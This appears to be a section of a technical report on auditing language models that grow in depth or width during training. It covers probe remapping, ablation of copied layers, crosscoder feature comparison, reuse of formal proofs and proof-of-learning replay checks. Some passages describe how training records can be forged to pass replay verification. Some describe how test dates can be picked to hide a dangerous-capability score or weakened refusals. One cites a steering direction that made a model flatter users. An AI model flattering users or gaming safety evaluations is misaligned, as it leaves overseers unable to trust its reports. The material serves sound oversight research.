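Suppose engineers use MIDAS to grow a model from 24 layers to 28, with layers numbered from 1. MIDAS copies layers 9 to 12 and inserts the copies directly after layer 12, as layers 13 to 16. The old layers 13 to 24 move up four places, so the old layer 16 is now layer 20. A probe left on layer 16 now reads the residual stream after the copy of layer 12.

The correct mapping depends on the growth rule:

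| Layer before growth | Position after MIDAS | Position after LIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| 9–10 | 9–10 and 13–14 | 9–10 |
| 11–12 | 11–12 and 15–16 | 11–12 and 15–16 |
| 13–14 | 17–18 | 13–14 and 17–18 |
| 15–24 | 19–28 | 19–28 |

The two 28-layer models differ only in layers 13 and 14, so the difference is easy to overlook. Other rules move layers much further. *Landscape-Aware Growing* considers rules that keep the new layers together and rules that mix them with the old ones. When engineers double a 24-layer model, the old layer 16 becomes layers 31 and 32 if they repeat each layer in place, or layers 16 and 40 if they repeat the whole stack.

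An error of one layer can matter. *CircuitProbe* (2026) studies finished models that run a block of layers twice, which improves their reasoning if the block is in the right place. The useful blocks were typically three to five layers long, and moving the repeated block by one layer in either direction removed the improvement or made the model worse.

The probe may still fail after the auditor moves it to layer 20, because the stream there has passed through four extra layers. Unless those layers output zero, the auditor has to retest the probe on labelled examples. Layers 1 to 12 receive the same inputs as before, so immediately after MIDAS grows the network, their activations should match the old ones, apart from rounding. If they don't, either the mapping is wrong or something else changed.

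### Ablating one copy or both

When a unit that contributes 1.2 is split into two equal copies, ablating one removes only 0.6, although the network's function hasn't changed. An auditor who flags every unit that contributes at least 1 would have flagged the original but would miss both copies.

The effect on behaviour can be more misleading. Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever this contribution is above 0.5. Ablating the original unit changes the answer, but ablating either copy leaves 0.6, so the answer stays the same and both copies look unimportant. If the split is uneven, with contributions of 0.9 and 0.3, ablating the larger copy changes the answer and ablating the smaller one doesn't. The larger copy then seems responsible for the whole behaviour.

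Copied layers raise a different problem because they run one after the other. Two copies of a layer that computes x ← x + max(0, x + 1) take x from 1 to 3 and then to 7. Ablating either copy gives a final value of 3, a drop of 4, while ablating both gives 1, a drop of 6. The two separate drops add up to 8, more than the joint drop, because the second layer amplifies what the first one adds.

The auditor can measure this mismatch as

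interaction = joint effect − sum of single effects

For the two layers, the interaction is 6 − 8 = −2. For the equal copies of the unit, it is 1 if a changed answer counts as 1, because ablating either copy alone leaves the answer unchanged, but ablating both changes it. A positive interaction means the copies can cover for each other, and a negative one means the effects of the two ablations overlap or depend on each other.

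Fixed networks also contain redundant parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that different circuits (sets of connected components) in a transformer can be functionally interchangeable, but in a fixed network nothing indicates which components to ablate together. The 3-billion-parameter LIDAS model has 576 attention heads, which make 165,600 possible pairs. A lineage sorts the heads into 64 families of nine, so the auditor can start with 64 joint ablations. These ablations won't detect heads in different families that compensate for each other.

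### A procedure for one growth step

No published protocol seems to cover growth steps, but these problems suggest the following order:

1. **Save checkpoints on both sides.** Save one just before the insertion, another just after it with no training in between, and a third once the loss has recovered.
2. **Record lineage.** For every unit, head and layer in the larger network, record its ancestor, or note that it has none. Also record any rescaling of its weights. Give each unit a permanent identifier if the growth rule can reuse a dead unit's slot.
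3. **Remap the indices.** Update every probe, list of important components and saved ablation. Apply the maps in order if there are several growth steps. If a second step inserts four layers after layer 14, for example, the original layer 16 moves from 20 to 24. Then check that activations below the insertion match.
4. **Ablate copies singly and together.** Use the same inputs and measurement each time, and compare the results with ablations of randomly chosen components.
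5. **Compare features.** Run the same text through both checkpoints, using the lineage to decide which layers to compare.

If the developer kept no record of lineage, an auditor might be able to recover it from the weights by looking for unusually similar pairs of layers. In *UpLoop*'s 370-million-parameter model, layers copied at the last growth step were still recognisably similar at the end of training, but longer training might erase the resemblance.

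### Why separately trained dictionaries are hard to match

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore study features, which are directions in the space of activations that ideally each correspond to one recognisable pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such features from a model's activations. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

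ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is an activation vector from the model, z lists the strength of every feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The function σ keeps the strengths from being negative. The dictionary usually has many more features than h has entries, but only a few are active at once. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder vector. A feature with the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, for example, reconstructs the activation (3, 4). Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most strengths at zero.

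If you compare two checkpoints by training a dictionary on each and matching the features, the dictionaries can differ even when the model hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared between dictionaries that started from different random weights.

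In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and matched two features if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

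The features that rarely reappeared also had less effect on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable features, to allow for their being active less often, and the effect was still much smaller. Together, the unstable features covered similar regions of the activation space in each dictionary, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A failed match therefore doesn't show that the model has lost a feature. Training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint would show how many features fail to match even when the model hasn't changed.

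Cosine similarity can match features across a growth step only if their vectors have the same number of dimensions, so it works after adding layers but not after widening the residual stream. One partial solution is to start each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one, which Barez and colleagues say keeps the features matched. After widening the stream, engineers would first have to extend the old dictionary's vectors.

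### One dictionary for several networks

A crosscoder avoids matching separate dictionaries by learning one for several networks at once. For each token, it takes an activation vector x from every network and computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c x_c + b)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_c

The subscript c identifies the network. The two networks share one list of feature strengths, f, but each has its own encoder and decoder. Feature 500 is therefore the same dictionary entry for both networks, even if they represent it in different directions. Their activation vectors can also have different numbers of entries, so a crosscoder can compare a network before and after widening.

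The relative decoder norm measures how strongly each network represents a feature:

R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

where d_old and d_new are the feature's two decoder vectors and ‖d‖ is the length of d. Suppose d_old is (0.3, 0.4) and d_new, from a wider network, is (1, 1, 0.5). Their lengths are 0.5 and 1.5, so R = 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the feature is stronger in the new network. A value near 0 means that the feature is almost exclusive to the old network, a value near 1 means that it is almost exclusive to the new one, and 0.5 means that it is equally strong in both.

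Adding layers can change the overall size of the activations, which can distort this measure. If the activations are twice as large in the grown network, a feature that is otherwise equally strong in both networks has R = 2/3. The auditor should therefore rescale the activations first.

### Features that appear and fade during training

*Crosscoding Through Time* (September 2025) applied crosscoders to saved checkpoints of three language models of about 1 billion parameters each. The researchers used activations from the middle layer and tested whether the models made verbs agree with their subjects. In one model, Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion.

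A large decoder norm doesn't prove that the model uses a feature for the task, so the study also estimated how much removing each feature would favour the wrong verb. For each feature, it then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the total across the checkpoints being compared, so effects of 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.4 at another give shares of 0.2 and 0.8.

Early features often detected particular word fragments, and many later ones detected grammatical categories. The shares at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 for a feature that detected the fragment "-ans", and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 for one that detected prepositions. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so an auditor who tracked only accuracy would have missed these changes.

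The method is practical at this size, taking roughly six hours on one A100 graphics processor to compare two checkpoints and 12 hours to compare three. It is described in the study as independent of architecture, but was used there only to compare checkpoints from the same training run, which all had the same shape. People also had to decide what each feature meant, and early features were particularly hard to interpret.

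### A changing unembedding

In October 2026, He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied the same idea to weights instead of activations. They studied the unembedding, the matrix that converts a model's final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Each token has its own row w, and its score is h · w, where h is the hidden state. The change in the score between two checkpoints is

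Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A model can therefore get better at a task because its hidden states improve, because its unembedding does, or both. With single numbers in place of vectors, if the hidden state h rises from 2 to 3 and the unembedding weight w rises from 1 to 2, the score hw rises from 2 to 6. Of that increase of 4, the change in h alone contributes 1, the change in w alone contributes 2, and the two changes together contribute the remaining 1. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't separate these contributions.

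He and colleagues trained one dictionary on the unembedding rows from 32 checkpoints of each model, partly because separate dictionaries are hard to match. In three Pythia models, the unembedding reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By training step 512, a probe on the hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could identify almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. An auditor who judged by the outputs would have concluded that the model hadn't learned the distinction.

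The same mistake is possible after a growth step. Inserting layers can change the final hidden state immediately while the unembedding stays the same, so poor outputs don't prove the information is gone. Training a new probe on the hidden states would help show whether it is still there.

This method also has an advantage for depth-grown models, because their unembedding has one row per token throughout training. The auditor can match these rows by token before and after growth without needing their lineage. But the dictionary covers only the unembedding and provides little information about what the inserted layers do.

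### Comparing different architectures

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (February 2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken made the first crosscoder comparisons between models with different architectures. For one comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the text had to be aligned first.

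They also addressed a bias in ordinary crosscoders. Training reduces the total reconstruction error across both models, so it favors features that help with both. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A shared feature would reduce the error by 3 in each model, and a new one would reduce it by 5 in the larger model only. Training would favor the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 6, even though the new one matters more to the larger model. An ordinary crosscoder could therefore miss the features that growth added.

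The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, an alternative to the ordinary crosscoder, reserves some features for each model. A reserved feature has a decoder vector of zero for the other model, so its relative norm R is exactly 0 or 1. In the ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89 towards Llama.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the method in several ways:

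- On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually produced more false positives.
- They took a direction that made Llama flatter the user, translated it through the shared features and added it to Qwen's activations. Qwen became similarly flattering, which suggests that the dictionary had aligned the two models properly.
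- They tried to transfer supposedly exclusive features to the other model through a separately trained linear map. Reserved features were more likely to fail this transfer than the most exclusive features from an ordinary crosscoder.

The Llama and Qwen comparison found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and a Qwen feature that shifted answers towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A separate comparison found a feature that the researchers hadn't known to look for, which controlled GPT-OSS-20B's refusals over copyright.

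However, most of the features labelled exclusive didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also varied across five training runs with different random weights or numbers of reserved features. The broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features about Chinese politics in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find possible differences, which researchers should then verify by other means.

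A feature that a crosscoder finds only in the grown network may also be an old one that has changed direction. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods can't distinguish this from a feature that training introduced. The auditor should therefore first check whether the old network did the same thing in another way.

### Using these tools on grown networks

No published study seems to have used a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder to compare a network before and after growth, so we can only infer that they would be useful for this. In some ways, the task should be easier than comparing Llama with Qwen, because the two checkpoints usually use the same tokenizer and much of the larger network comes from the smaller one.

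The close relationship could also cause problems. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method could work poorly when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. A grown checkpoint and its predecessor may be more like that pair than like two unrelated models.

The auditor also has to choose which layers to compare. Pairing them by relative depth would match layer 12 of the 24-layer model with layer 14 of the 28-layer one, which under MIDAS is a copy of layer 10. Repeating the comparison with layers paired by ancestry would show whether the result depends on this choice.

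The closest existing study concerns learning a series of tasks, which is one reason engineers grow networks. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained a fixed-size vision transformer on five image-classification tasks in turn and used a crosscoder to compare the model after each task. As accuracy on old tasks fell, the decoder vectors of the features important to those tasks mostly shrank.

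Masip and colleagues built new classifiers from the later decoder vectors to test whether the features had only changed direction. Accuracy recovered on the first task but only slightly on the others, so the features had probably weakened. The same test could help explain why a network loses an ability after growth, but this was a small demonstration and its results may depend on the crosscoder.

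### Fixed networks drift too

Tracking features is also difficult in fixed networks, as Wilam's code model showed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied language models that, early in training, had a harmful tendency to copy a repeated name. A computation that suppressed the copying became important only later, so an auditor who examined only the final checkpoint would have an incomplete account of how the behaviour developed. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop, says that most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

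Growth adds to this difficulty, but a lineage compensates for some of it:

| What the auditor wants | Fixed network | Grown, with lineage | Grown, without lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same component later | Same position | Follow the map | Search for it |
| Subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's | Yes, for all weights | Only for matched weights | Not reliably |
| Assume that a component kept its role | No | No | No |
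| Know which components began as copies | Usually none did | Yes | Only if they still look similar |

A lineage helps most after depth growth, because matched layers keep the same shape and the auditor can subtract their old weights from their new ones. After width growth, the auditor must first undo any rescaling, and can then subtract only the parts of each matrix that existed before. The new parts have no earlier values, even if they began as copies. New layers with random weights have no ancestors, so the lineage can record only when they appeared.

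The auditor can estimate how much growth adds to ordinary drift by comparing two equally long periods of training, one with a growth step and one without. Suppose 90% of features match between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart without growth, and 80% match over 2,000 steps that include a growth step. The match rate is then 10 percentage points lower with growth. The two periods should have similar learning rates and come from similar stages of training, since features can change faster early on. Repeating both comparisons with several dictionaries would show whether the 10-point difference is larger than the variation between dictionaries.

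## Which test results and proofs survive a growth step

A lineage helps an auditor carry over findings about a network's internals, but other evidence doesn't refer to particular components. Behavioural tests record the network's outputs on a finite list of inputs. Formal proofs establish a property of its output for every input in a region, such as every image within a small distance of a given one. Training records document how the developer produced the weights.

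A test score or proof describes one set of weights, so it may no longer hold for the network when those weights change, whereas an accurate record of the first 50,000 training steps stays accurate regardless of later changes.

### What carries over

Let f be the network just before growth and g the network just after it. An input-output guarantee has the form

for every x in region X, f(x) lies in set Y

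If growth preserves the output exactly, the original network f and the grown network g satisfy g(x) = f(x) for every input x. Any statement proved about f's outputs is therefore also true of g's and needs no new proof. Test scores carry over for the same reason. A language model that picks its words at random keeps the same probabilities, though individual answers can differ.

This argument covers only statements about inputs and outputs. A finding about "layer 12" has to be remapped to the corresponding part of g. The network's response to fine-tuning or pruning has to be tested again, because both procedures act on the weights, and g's weights differ from f's.

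Further training ends the exact equality, but a guarantee can survive if it has a margin. Suppose a verifier has proved that the score for class A exceeds the score for class B by at least 0.3 throughout a region. If neither score moves by more than ε, the worst case is that A falls by ε and B rises by ε, so

new gap ≥ 0.3 − 2ε

If ε is 0.1, a gap of at least 0.1 remains and A still wins everywhere in the region. If ε is 0.16, the lower bound on the gap is −0.02, so the old proof no longer rules out a win for B. A may still win, since the gap wouldn't change if both scores rose by 0.16. The auditor can sometimes prove that a larger gap remains by bounding the change in the gap directly.

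The bound ε on how much a score can change has to hold for every input in the region the proof covers. Comparing the two networks on 10,000 sample inputs gives the largest change among those inputs, but the scores for another input could change more. Small changes also add up. Suppose the proof guarantees a gap of 0.30 between two scores, and every 100 training steps can move each score by up to 0.04. The gap can then shrink by up to 0.08 per 100 steps, so at least 0.06 remains after 300 steps, but 400 steps could eliminate it. The auditor should therefore measure changes from the checkpoint that the proof describes, not from the latest one.

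Rounding uses up some of the margin too. Growth that preserves the output in exact arithmetic can still change it slightly on a computer, because the larger network may add numbers in a different order. The change is usually tiny, but its size depends on the number format. Many language models use bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Rounding two scores in that range can move each by up to 0.0625 and the gap between them by up to 0.125, which is over 40% of the certified 0.3. Rounding inside the network can add to this.

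Behavioural results have no such margin, but a test score can't move by more than the share of answers that changed. Suppose the old network got 92% on a test and the new one gives different answers to 3% of the questions. Its score must be between 89% and 95%, because the marks for the other answers don't change. If people do the marking, they need to mark only the changed answers. This bound doesn't cover questions outside the test.

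### Reusing an old proof

When the margin is too small, the auditor needs a new proof, which can take a lot of computation. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, give a small example of how a verifier works. The input lies between −5 and 3, and the output must stay between −2 and 12. Passing the whole input range through the network layer by layer gives an output range of 0 to 13, which exceeds the upper limit, but this calculation overestimates the true range. Splitting the input range at −1 gives output ranges of 2 to 10 and 0 to 5, both within the required limits.

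Many verifiers split on hidden ReLU units instead, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Twenty undecided units can produce up to about a million cases. Even small networks can be too hard to verify. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to find how much change to each of 1,000 images a small digit classifier could tolerate. Their improved method finished 185 images within the time limit, compared with 160 for the ordinary method.

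Incremental verification uses the old proof to speed up the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, IVAN, that saves the tree of cases from the old proof and starts from it when the weights change. In the paper's worked example, the old tree has nine nodes, five of which are final cases. A fresh proof calculates bounds for all nine, while one that starts from the old tree calculates them only for the five final cases. IVAN also removes splits that helped little, which reduces the number to three. It was 2.4 times as fast as existing verifiers on average for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The old result only guides the search, so IVAN still checks every remaining case on the new network.

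*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar approach, which checks whether each branch of the old proof still holds and re-solves only the branches that fail. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* considers how to carry results over after fine-tuning or after engineers enlarge the range of inputs that the proof must cover.

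Proof transfer shortens later proofs by storing templates. A template gives a range of values for each unit in a middle layer, such that the network's output satisfies the property whenever the units' values fall within those ranges. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates for proving several properties of one network. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) adapted them to modified networks in a tool called FANC.

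In FANC's worked example, a template allows one unit to range from 0.5 to 3.5 and another from −2 to 1. The inputs under study give these units ranges of 1.5 to 2.5 and −2 to −1. Both fit inside the template, so the verifier can skip the later layers. Before using the template on a modified network, FANC adjusts it and checks that it is still valid. The median speed-up was 1.55 times for networks stored at lower numerical precision and 1.48 times for pruned ones.

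| Method | What may change | Added units or layers? |
|---|---|---|
| IVAN | Weights | No |
| FANC | Weights, if each layer's output changes little | No |
| Wei and Liu | Weights or the input region | No |
| Elsaleh and colleagues | The question, if it becomes narrower | No |

IVAN and FANC both require the old and new networks to have the same architecture. IVAN's tree labels each case with particular ReLU units, and FANC compares the two networks' outputs layer by layer. Wei and Liu subtract the old weight matrices from the new ones, which requires matrices of the same shape.

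For some growth rules, an auditor could probably work around this restriction, though nobody seems to have tested this. If new units start with zero outgoing weights, the old network is equivalent to a larger one with some disconnected units, so the old cases still prove the same property just after growth. Later training changes only the weights, so the auditor could use IVAN or FANC until the next growth step.

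Copying a unit can make a guarantee harder to prove even when the network's output stays the same. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and its outgoing weight is 0.8. Two copies with weights of 1 and −0.2 make the same total contribution, between 0 and 0.8. But a verifier that treats the copies as independent calculates a range of −0.2 to 1, which could prevent it from proving a guarantee that is still true. Splitting the weight evenly into 0.4 and 0.4 keeps the calculated range at 0 to 0.8.

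If inserting copied layers changes the network's output, the network needs a new proof. At the moment of growth, the layers below the insertion are unchanged, so the verifier could reuse the ranges it calculated for them. Wei and Liu do this for unchanged layers in a network whose shape stays the same.

### The limits of proof sharing

Reusing a proof doesn't always save time, even when the network stays the same. In August 2026, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied how often templates help when a verifier has to answer many related questions about one network. Ignoring the cost of making and checking templates, the share of work saved is

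ρ(L − k)/L

where L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, and ρ is the share of questions that fit it. In a seven-layer network, a template at layer 2 that fits 60% of questions saves about 43% of the work. One at layer 6 that fits every question saves only 14%, because the verifier has already done most of the calculation by then.

Das and colleagues found that ρ varied widely with the dataset, the layer and the training method. They trace much of this variation to units that the verifier can't settle as on or off. If different questions leave different units undecided, a template that covers all the questions has to be so loose that it proves nothing. An earlier policy of always placing templates at the same layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast in some tests and up to 14% slower in others. Their tool, FastCert, first tries a sample of 200 questions and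 skips templates that are unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier policy on average.

These limits affect speed but not validity, because a question that doesn't fit the template goes through the ordinary calculation. The study didn't cover growth, and its largest network had 8,448 neurons. For a grown language model, an auditor will mostly have to rely on behavioural tests.

### Checking how the developer trained the network

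Tests and proofs don't establish that a developer used the stated data and procedure. Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to check this. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the training between checkpoints to see whether it produces the saved weights. Zhang and colleagues in 2022 and Fang and colleagues in 2023 then showed how to forge records that pass this check with less computation than honest training. The verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences, which presumably makes forgery easier.

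Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, combine this kind of replay with a statistical check. The trainer first publishes a blueprint that fixes the data, architecture, settings and procedure. During training, the trainer saves the weights, optimiser state and batch order at the start of every 50-step segment, and after each pass through the data publishes a short digital fingerprint of these files. Changing a file later would change its fingerprint. The verifier then picks segments at random, replays them and calculates

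replay error = ‖w_replay − w_saved‖ / ‖w_replay − w_start‖

The error is the distance between the replayed and saved end points, divided by how far the replay moved the weights. If the replay moves the weights by 2 and ends 0.01 from the saved point, the error is 0.005. If the trainer skipped the segment and saved the starting weights as the end point, the error is 1.

If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier replays k segments, the chance that it misses every fake one is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With 10% fake segments, this bound is 35% for 10 replays and falls below 5% at 29. In the experiments, 31% to 49% of runs with 10% fake segments passed 10 replays. One possible reason some rates exceeded the bound is that a partly fake segment can still fall within the tolerance.

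The statistical check compares measurements such as loss and gradient size with those from the verifier's own training run. It detected strong tampering with the gradients but couldn't distinguish fake segments from honest ones when the forger copied genuine statistics and added a little noise. Replay detected every run with altered gradients or corrupted labels, because these attacks affected every segment.

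SciCheck is far from being able to audit a large model. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks of up to about 500,000 parameters, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the model again. They didn't test forgeries designed to pass replay. The method as described also doesn't check that the segments join into one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. Even a perfect record would show only that the developer followed the blueprint, and the model could still be unsafe.

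### What growth adds to the record

A growth step breaks the replay calculation, because the verifier can't subtract the weights of a 4-layer network from those of an 8-layer one. The verifier should instead end one segment just before the insertion, carry out the growth step separately and begin a new segment just after it. This requires some extra information:

| Item | What the verifier does with it |
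|---|---|
| Growth rule | Repeats the insertion, including any rescaling |
| Trigger | Checks that the network grew at the right time and place |
| Random seed | Regenerates any random weights or noise |
| Mapping of weights | Links each new layer or unit to its source |
| Optimiser state | Restores the running averages for old and new weights |

Leaving out the optimiser state can make an honest developer's training run look falsified. Suppose Adam's stored averages for a weight would make its next step about a tenth of the learning rate. If the developer kept these averages but the verifier resets them, Adam's usual correction for empty averages makes the first replayed step about equal to the full learning rate, which is about ten times the developer's step.

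Checking the insertion takes little compute. If the rule only copies layers, the new weights should match their sources exactly, and the verifier doesn't need to train anything. But random sampling would usually miss the growth step. A run of 150,000 steps has 3,000 segments of 50 steps, so 10 random replays have only a 0.3% chance of including the segment that follows a particular growth step. The verifier should therefore check every growth step and choose only the other segments at random.

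The statistical check would also need changes. SciCheck records 13 statistics for the whole network and one for each tracked layer, so the total would rise from 17 to 21 to 25 as a model grew from 4 to 8 to 12 layers. A legitimate growth step can also make the loss jump, which could look like tampering unless the model in the verifier's own run grows in the same way. A fixed schedule makes this easy, but a data-driven rule might trigger growth at different times in the two runs.

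### A retest plan

Suppose a language model starts with 4 layers, grows to 8 at step 50,000 and to 12 at step 100,000 by copying layers, and finishes training at step 150,000. No published plan seems to exist for such a model, but the evidence so far suggests this schedule:

| When | Layers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50,000, before insertion | 4 | Run all behavioural tests, probes and ablations, and save the outputs |
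| Step 50,000, after insertion | 8 | Compare outputs on the same inputs, check the insertion against the record, and run a short set of tests |
| Steps 50,500, 51,000, 52,000 and 55,000 | 8 | Repeat the short set, and continue if scores are still changing |
| After recovery | 8 | Run all behavioural tests again, retrain the probes and ablate copied parts together |
| Step 100,000, before insertion | 8 | Run everything again as a baseline for the next growth step |
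| Step 100,000, after insertion | 12 | Repeat the checks made after the first insertion |
| Steps 100,500, 101,000, 102,000 and 105,000 | 12 | Repeat the short set, and continue if scores are still changing |
| After recovery | 12 | Run everything again |
| Step 150,000 | 12 | Test the finished model in full, including its response to fine-tuning |

If the auditor has formal proofs for any part of the system, they should apply the margin test after each insertion and rerun the verifier wherever the margin is too small. The finished model needs its own proofs, because training continues for 50,000 steps after the last insertion.

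The auditor should define recovery before training starts. A reasonable definition is that the loss has returned to its level before growth and the main test scores have stopped rising over three checkpoints. The test scores are needed because the loss averages over all kinds of text, and one ability could recover later than the rest. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a change of a point or two could be due to chance.

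A model can return to its old loss before it has finished benefiting from its new layers. Bu's one-layer model took about 30,000 steps after growing to catch up with a fixed-size model. The plan therefore includes another full test at step 100,000, even if the model appears to have recovered by step 55,000.

A growth step can temporarily disrupt a model's abilities, so testing the model only right after the step could lead to a wrong decision about safety. Suppose the developer must add safeguards if the model scores above 50% on a test of a dangerous skill, and the model scores 45% before growth, 20% right after it and 60% after recovery. The 20% score is accurate for that checkpoint, but if the auditor stopped testing there, the developer would continue without safeguards that the model needs a few thousand steps later.

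Growth that preserves the output avoids the temporary drop, but a test just after it would still give 45%, because the new layers haven't learned anything yet. The drop can also affect desirable behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, so a model might look less safe just after growth than it will be after recovery. A developer who chooses the test date could exploit either effect, so the auditor should set the dates in advance.
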